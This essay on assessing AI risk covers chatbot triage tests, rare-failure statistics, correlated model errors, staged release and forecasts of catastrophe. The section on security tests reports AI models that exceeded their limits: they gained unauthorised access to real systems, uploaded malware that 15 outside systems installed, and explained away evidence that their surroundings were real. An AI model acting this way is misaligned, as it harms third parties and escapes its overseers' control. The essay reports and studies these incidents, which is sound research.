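*SymptomAI* (2026) describes a test of this approach in which researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents. Agents that conducted a full interview before suggesting a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than one that let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The researchers relied on users to report their true diagnoses, and the accuracy of the agents' diagnoses doesn't show whether users went on to seek the right care.

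Models often fail to ask for more information when they should, unless someone designs the system to do so. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on conversations in which patients revealed their symptoms gradually. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with instructions meant to help.

The risk also depends on how much background information a chatbot has. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a test of seven models on questions about caring for a wound after surgery. When the models had only the conversation, they made errors in an average of 68% of their answers. This fell to 63% when they also had details of the operation, and to 55% when they had the patient's aftercare handout as well. These findings favour PatientGPT's use of medical records and set questions. But even with all this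 information, the best model made errors in 39% of its answers, so access to records does not make a chatbot safe.

### The test is a setting too

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%). All 64 answers were based on four written cases, with details such as the patient's race and sex varied. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department, and could not ask questions.

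Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the instructions affected such results. They gave newer models a case of severe asthma and changed only the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

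The original test may not have made chatbots look more dangerous than they are. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original 60 cases, six models did worse when they answered patient-style messages in their own words than they did under the original instructions. The share of acceptable answers fell from 81.8% to 78.7%. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers that were not urgent enough rose from 17% to 50%.

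Even that increase is hard to interpret. All the answers in that 50% told the patient to get care the same day, and many answers in the models' own words told patients to seek faster help if a further check gave a worrying result. This might be good advice for someone who can do the check and reply, but it could be dangerous for someone who is alone and short of breath. A hospital can't assume that an error rate from either format will apply to its own patients.

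### Security tests with an open connection

Testers can be wrong about the setting of their own tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the released versions.

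The models could reach the whole internet, although the testers thought a harmful action could damage only practice machines. In one incident, a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In a sealed test, a model with the same abilities could have made the same upload without harming anyone.

The models' behaviour contributed to the incidents, as did the open connection. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.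 Claude Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company, but it became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

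Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. None combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulated test that does. In it, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This suggests that the newer models are safer, but they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their rate on a real network might therefore be higher or lower than 30%.

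The incidents were also hard to find, and a company that had trusted its own description of the tests would have had no reason to look for them. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 test records, missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as severe.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context. They are mainly concerned with misuse. A phishing email might ask an employee to open a link before an urgent deadline, just as a genuine email from a colleague might. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only way to guarantee that the model never helps with phishing would be for it to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that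 the main defences belong outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming emails and blocks dangerous links.

This argument is convincing when a model receives one harmless-looking request at a time. It is weaker for an AI agent that researches the victim, writes the email and builds the web page, because the agent has information about the whole scheme and could refuse. However, an attacker could divide the work among several models so that none has enough information to recognize the scheme and refuse.

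Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the danger is that people will rely on bad medical or legal advice. The British trial suggests that they concede too much here. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested on their own, but that result was a very poor guide to what happened when people used them.

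Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its setting, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. A similar argument applies to assessment. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a particular actor could do with a model, or sometimes what the model could do itself. Some abilities would be dangerous in many settings, whoever the actor was. For example, the ability to break into well-defended computers could do serious harm if a criminal used the model, if a company's agent misunderstood its instructions, or if a tester left a connection open.

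Suppose an assessor lists 20 realistic settings for a model, and the ability to break into computers would make serious harm possible in 18 of them. An assessor who finds that the model has this ability learns a lot about its risk, even before anyone has chosen a setting. But if another ability matters in only 2 of the settings, the assessor learns little from testing for it without knowing where the model will be used.

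Narayanan and Kapoor would also test models for such abilities. They think any model can be misused, so red-teaming cannot settle that question, but they want testers to use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The disagreement is therefore over whether a company can call a model safe based on such tests. The incidents at Anthropic suggest that it cannot. The gap between 80% and 30% comes from the models, since the test was the same. But even the more reckless model would have harmed no outside systems if the connection had been closed, and the more cautious ones might have harmed some while it was open.

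Developers who publish a model's weights have the most reason to test the model itself, because they have to judge it before release without knowing where people will use it. An ability that would cause harm in most settings is a strong reason not to publish the weights, even if the developer cannot predict which of those settings will come first.

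## How does the scale of deployment change the risk?

Even when the system and its setting stay the same, the total risk grows with the number of times people use it.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice with probability p each time someone asks it a question. It avoids doing so with probability 1 − p. If the questions are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on another no likelier, the chatbot gets through n of them safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

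1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results when p is 1 in 10 million.

| Number of queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically certain |

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10 million queries. A test of 100,000 queries would have a 99% chance of showing no failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the chatbot would give dangerous advice about 100 times daily.

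Scale also multiplies the chatbot's benefits, so those 100 failures are not in themselves a reason to withdraw it. If people would otherwise have used a search engine that misled them twice as often, the chatbot prevents 100 failures a day. The risk to each user also doesn't depend on how many other people use the chatbot. Someone who asks ten questions a day has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting dangerous advice in a year.

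The calculation is different for a disaster that society can't allow to happen even once. If each query had a one in a trillion chance of causing one, a service with a billion queries a day would have about a 31% chance of causing at least one within a year.

Attackers can also get a rare harmful answer by repeating a request, because a model's answers vary at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. Another model graded the answers, so grading errors could explain part of the rise. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least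 one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. This grader's error rate was probably lower, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests given to a different model, Olmo-3-7B.

### What a clean test proves

Testers who see no failures in n trials can work out how high the failure rate p might still be. They find the rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing no failures by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate therefore runs from zero to about 3/n, a result statisticians call the "rule of three".

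In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons, some of whom claimed series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The rule applies equally well to Hartford's pilot of PatientGPT. Four hundred conversations without an apparent safety problem are compatible with a problem rate as high as 3 in 400, or 1 in 133.

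If a test of 100,000 queries finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. The true number could also be 100, or zero. To lower the limit to 1 in 10 million, testers would have to check the answers to 30 million queries and find no failures. Ruling out a one in a trillion chance of disaster this way would take 3 trillion queries.

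The rule gives an upper limit, which people can mistake for an estimate. A chatbot with no failures in 1,000 queries has a limit a hundred times as high as one with none in 100,000, but it may be the safer of the two. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official drug-safety guidance favours the rule for side effects that nobody saw in the trials but patients reported later, which can make some of them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using everything else known about the event.

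The limit can also be too low. If testers reword each of 1,000 questions 100 times, and all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, they have run only 1,000 independent trials and the limit is 3 in 1,000. The rule also assumes a constant failure rate. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI systems have one, because fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how the systems make decisions.

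### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A count of failures leaves out how close a model came to failing. Two chatbots might both refuse a dangerous request, even if one had a 1 in 10 chance of complying and the other 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure this chance for each query and call it the "elicitation probability". They use it to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

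Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record. The researchers rank the test queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability is roughly what to expect from the most dangerous 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest is roughly what to expect from the most dangerous 1 in 100. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. For many kinds of data, the theory predicts that the highest scores will fall close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to rarer queries.

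If each probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, the line means that the k of the most dangerous query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, k halves each time.

| Most dangerous query out of | k | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
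| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Testers who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But a deployment of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one with a 1 in 10 chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tried this on model-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, less than half as often as those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An error of a factor of ten is tolerable for deciding which dangers need more testing, but too large for deciding whether a model meets a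 precise risk threshold.

Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. But a model could express the same information in many other ways, and measuring the chance of any harmful answer normally requires a great many samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model is a thousandth as likely to produce each of those 50. The estimate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a query's wording could alter the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate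 for one query is weak evidence about similar ones.

### When real queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses. Their largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the method to work at such scales, but nobody can check this before release.

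In a follow-up study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one of the worse cases, their forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was too low by a factor of about 60.

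The method can fail this way when the test lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 is in a language in which a model's safeguards barely work. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million queries will include about 20. A line fitted to the scores of the other queries can't predict how the model will respond to those 20.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, but by a median factor of only 3.3 on the toxic prompts. A kind of input missing from the training data could presumably still make the forecast wrong.

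Another approach is to make the test queries more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's reply and has the new model write its own. Using about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI estimated how often new models would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about their use of tools. The estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5. The models rarely took these conversations for tests, which makes the results more reliable.

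Replaying conversations can't replace forecasting, because it can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Developers could combine the two methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations, which would make the test queries more realistic, though users may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one.

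### When many users fail together

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, but does not show whether they will happen together. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of losing their AI system for a day. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals lose it in a typical year, and more than 30 almost never do. If all the hospitals rely on one model and lose it only when a faulty update disables it everywhere, then on average all 1,000 lose it on the same day in one year out of 100, and none lose it in the other 99.

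The expected number of failures is 10 a year in both cases, but the expected harm is probably greater when the hospitals fail together. A hospital in trouble can normally send patients to its neighbours, but not if they are in trouble too. When the hospitals fail together, an assessor who looked at the past decade would also have about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

Using models from different companies prevents shared mistakes less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different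 companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that use AI to rank job applicants for the same kind of job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job. But a test of any one model would not show how many applicants would get no interview anywhere.

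Shared models can also benefit applicants. In a second simulation, each firm hired one person and each applicant could accept one offer. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired. The firms did best with the latest models from different companies, which were accurate enough to make up for their similarity.

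In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether models agree as much as such studies suggest. Models may fail the same question because it is hard, just as two students who never met may both fail the hardest question in an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and for some pairs it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a fault, the questions it affects will look difficult, and the analysis will not detect the fault. For one of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models agreed because of question difficulty or a shared fault.

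This dispute matters less for estimating harm than for choosing a remedy. An applicant whom 20 firms reject is out of work whether the models share a fault or the CV is hard for any model to judge. But buying a different model will not help if the CV is hard for all of them.

### Effects that appear only with wide use

A system can cause harm at scale without malfunctioning. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a side street that can carry 300 cars an hour. In a trial with 100 drivers, each saves five minutes. When 3,000 drivers follow the same advice, the street jams, trapping residents as well. Multiplying the trial's results by 30 would have predicted a large saving of time.

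Something similar can happen with prices. Jo and colleagues note that firms that independently adopt similar pricing algorithms may keep prices high without intending to. A shop testing such an algorithm would see only its own profits, and customers would notice the harm only when they could no longer find a cheaper shop.

Widespread use of AI can also make shared information less varied. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites studies in which AI assistance made different people's writing and ideas more alike. AI can help one student organise an essay better, but if a million students make the same three arguments, readers lose the unusual ones. Later models can become less varied too, because models trained on text from other models can lose the rarer parts of the original data.

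The same may be true of skills. If one doctor forgets how to make a diagnosis without AI, colleagues can take over during an outage, but nobody can if a generation of doctors never learns. An assessor can't estimate these effects from a failure rate per use, because each use may be harmless or even helpful on its own.

### The dilemma of staged release

If tests cannot reveal everything, a developer can release a system to a few people first and expand gradually. The philosopher van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that prediction cannot deal with the unknowns of social change, and that people should treat the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. The framework adapts principles from medical research on human subjects: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*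 adds that calling something an experiment suggests people can stop or change it if the results are unacceptable.

A small trial can take a long time to reveal a rare failure, but a large one allows more failures before the developer can correct the fault. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses, each person uses it once a day, and the developer needs ten days to notice a failure and correct the fault. With 10,000 users, the first failure takes 100 days on average to appear, and everyone else goes without the system in the meantime. With 100 million users, the system fails about 100 times on the first day and about 1,000 times before the correction. Releasing the system to a million people first would reveal the fault within a day or so, with about ten failures before the correction.

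Wide use makes faults more harmful but also easier to find. A developer can also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas a hospital that discovers a common mistake among its doctors has to retrain them one by one. But someone has to notice the fault first, and patients who receive a plausible but wrong diagnosis may never realise it was wrong.

Gradual expansion works best for faults that show up quickly in individual cases. It works poorly for problems like the jammed street, where the system seems to succeed until the number of drivers passes a certain point. This is why Zanotti and colleagues want monitoring to continue after the trial. Even a large trial can miss harms that take years to develop. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors’ Overview*, cite asbestos and the pesticide DDT as examples.

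Developers could detect some effects of scale by concentrating a trial in one place. When 10,000 users are spread across a country, few of them will compete for the same street, job or customer. But if they make up most of the adults in one town, researchers can see how its traffic, shops and schools change, and compare the town with similar ones. The trial would still not show effects on national markets, and it would concentrate the danger on one community, including people who never agreed to use the system.

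## Can anyone estimate the probability of a harm that has not yet happened?

Staged release suits harms that a developer can observe in small numbers and then correct. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake, so assessors have to estimate the probability of such a harm before it first happens. This is hard because they have no record of past cases and no complete list of what could happen, and because the technology and the defences against it keep changing.

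### No record, no list and a moving target

Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of an event without past cases. For example, nobody has ever observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often one will happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) contrast this example with AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. There are plenty of small AI incidents, but nobody knows a law that relates their frequency to the frequency of catastrophes.

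Listing the possible harms is a separate problem from estimating how likely each one is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare AI with new drugs. Doctors may not know how likely a drug is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. With advanced AI, there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

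Participants in a workshop of 22 experts, described by Jackson and colleagues, suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen. If an assessor adds up five scenarios with a yearly chance of 0.2% each, the total is about 1%, and a sixth scenario could only raise it. But the total may not be a lower bound if the five estimates are too high. If the true chance of each were 0.02%, the total would be five times too high even if the assessor had missed five more equally likely scenarios.

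Even a correct estimate can go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models describe one likely route of attack against a fixed set of defences, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other within hours and change their methods from month to month. Suppose that 5% of attacks on hospitals succeed in January. New login checks cut this to 2% by April, but by September the attackers have found a way round them and succeed 8% of the time. An estimate that was accurate in January would be too high in April and too low in September. The participants generally wanted to update risk models whenever the evidence changed, for example after the release of a much more capable AI model. They also worried that too few people work on risk modelling to keep up.

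An estimate also has to specify which precautions it assumes. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to explain why. If people were certain to divert any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a catastrophe would be almost zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to divert asteroids. An analyst can easily describe a world in which nobody tries to divert them. A world without AI precautions is much harder to describe, because making a system do what its owner wants is both a precaution and an ordinary part of building a product. Two forecasters may therefore give different probabilities only because they assume different amounts of safety work.

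Together, these problems put the gravest AI risks under deep uncertainty.

### The validation problem

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, because none have happened and the purpose of the model is to help prevent them. Insurers, by contrast, can check a model of flood risk against a century of floods. Near misses might serve as a substitute for past catastrophes, but few are well documented. Even models of cyberattacks, which are common, are hard to test against the past because sources disagree so much about the damage.

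Waiting would not help much either. Suppose one model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another gives 0.01%. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is about 82% under the first model and 99.8% under the second, so twenty such years would only slightly favour the lower estimate. If companies had added safeguards because of the higher estimate, nobody could tell whether that estimate had been wrong or the safeguards had worked.

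The workshop's participants proposed some partial checks. In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change one input at a time and see how much the result moves. If doubling the assumed number of attackers raises the estimated deaths only from 100 to 103 a year, an error in that number hardly affects the estimate. Analysts can also calculate Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it, and see whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the figures. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, because neither compares its estimates with real events.

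Experiments can test single steps in a risk model. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the researchers had planned for a success rate among people with language models that was almost eight times the actual rate. A risk model that used the planned rate would have overestimated that step by the same factor. But researchers cannot run a trial to find out how many people who could make a virus would release it.

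Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model only has to give people enough information to make reasonable decisions, not predict the future perfectly. This standard is fair, but the workshop did not settle which checks a model must pass to meet it.

### The tournament of 2022

Without a model that anyone can validate, assessors often ask people for their judgement. The largest careful attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of an American intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. Their record is mainly in geopolitics.

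According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants deliberated in four stages and worked in teams. The organisers offered money for good forecasts and for persuading others. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, had produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Forecasters had evidence to study on those questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that where there is little evidence, the method may only encourage people to stay close to the forecasts they have already seen.

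Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters did not reach a consensus, despite the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. According to the tournament's report, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

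Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system achieved gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

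The people who were most accurate about the near future did not tend to agree about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, so these results don't show whose long-run estimates to trust.

### Capability and harm in the newest forecasts

The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks does not prove that their extinction estimate was too low, because predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting what harm will result. Suppose two people both give an 80% chance that AI will surpass human professionals this century, but one thinks such AI would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates would be 0.8% and 8%, a tenfold difference, even if they agreed about every future benchmark.

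The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of AI capability from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms strong human professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047.

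Forecasters can learn quickly how well they did on narrower questions. The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months left in the year, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But we may learn little else from a question precise enough to check. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

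The newest figures for harm are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

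| Median expert's estimate of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The earlier figure of 3% was for extinction, a much worse outcome than the later one, so this table does not show that experts have become more worried since 2022. A world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, for instance because governments were racing each other to build weapons, so the gap between the rows does not measure the effect of speed alone.

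The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters had been much less worried than AI experts about extinction, but they were slightly more confident that this smaller disaster would happen. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. Multiplying their two medians gives roughly a 31% chance by that date.

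### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and a forecaster's choice of 10% is not a reason. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, or to companies using such forecasts privately.

People usually justify a probability by pointing to past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

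A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as physics does for asteroid impacts. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. But that assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of AGI.

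A forecaster's track record is a poor guide to skill at judging rare events. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a million, and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is 10,000 times too high, but the error adds only about 0.0001 (0.01²) to the expected score. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01 (0.1²), a hundred times as much. A forecaster who is good at ordinary questions can therefore exaggerate every remote danger and still score better than other forecasters.

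Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to detect a forecaster who overestimates small risks. They compare someone who gives the true probability of every event with someone who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first person would get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it would take about a hundred million. The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimating severely, with an infinite penalty for giving a probability of zero to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose a higher number.

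Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. These biases are plausible, but both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to suspect that the estimates could be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they leave aside the reasons for this because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. But where the burden of proof lies doesn't determine whether the 3% estimate is too high or too low.

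Narayanan and Kapoor's case is convincing for extinction, and the near-zero correlations in the tournament support it. It is weaker for smaller, more frequent harms. In 2025, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime. The institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. That forecast has a reference class, and readers will be able to check it against the FBI's yearly figures. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of this kind, about economic effects or the abilities of AI.

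### Decisions imply probabilities

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials' decisions imply probabilities even when the officials don't state them. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $500 billion. On expected harm alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster without it is above 0.4%, since half of 0.4% of $500 billion is $1 billion. An official who rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

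Once someone states a probability, other people can criticise it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can complement scenario planning. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) likewise recommends that people who must act under uncertainty assign likelihoods to outcomes and update them as information arrives. Forecasters do update their views, at least on AI's importance. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale.

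Even unreliable estimates can help an official see which disagreements matter. If one adviser puts the chance of the $500 billion disaster at 1% and another at 3%, both estimates are above the 0.4% needed to justify the safeguard, so the official can buy it without settling the dispute. If the estimates are 0.1% and 3%, the decision depends on which adviser is right.

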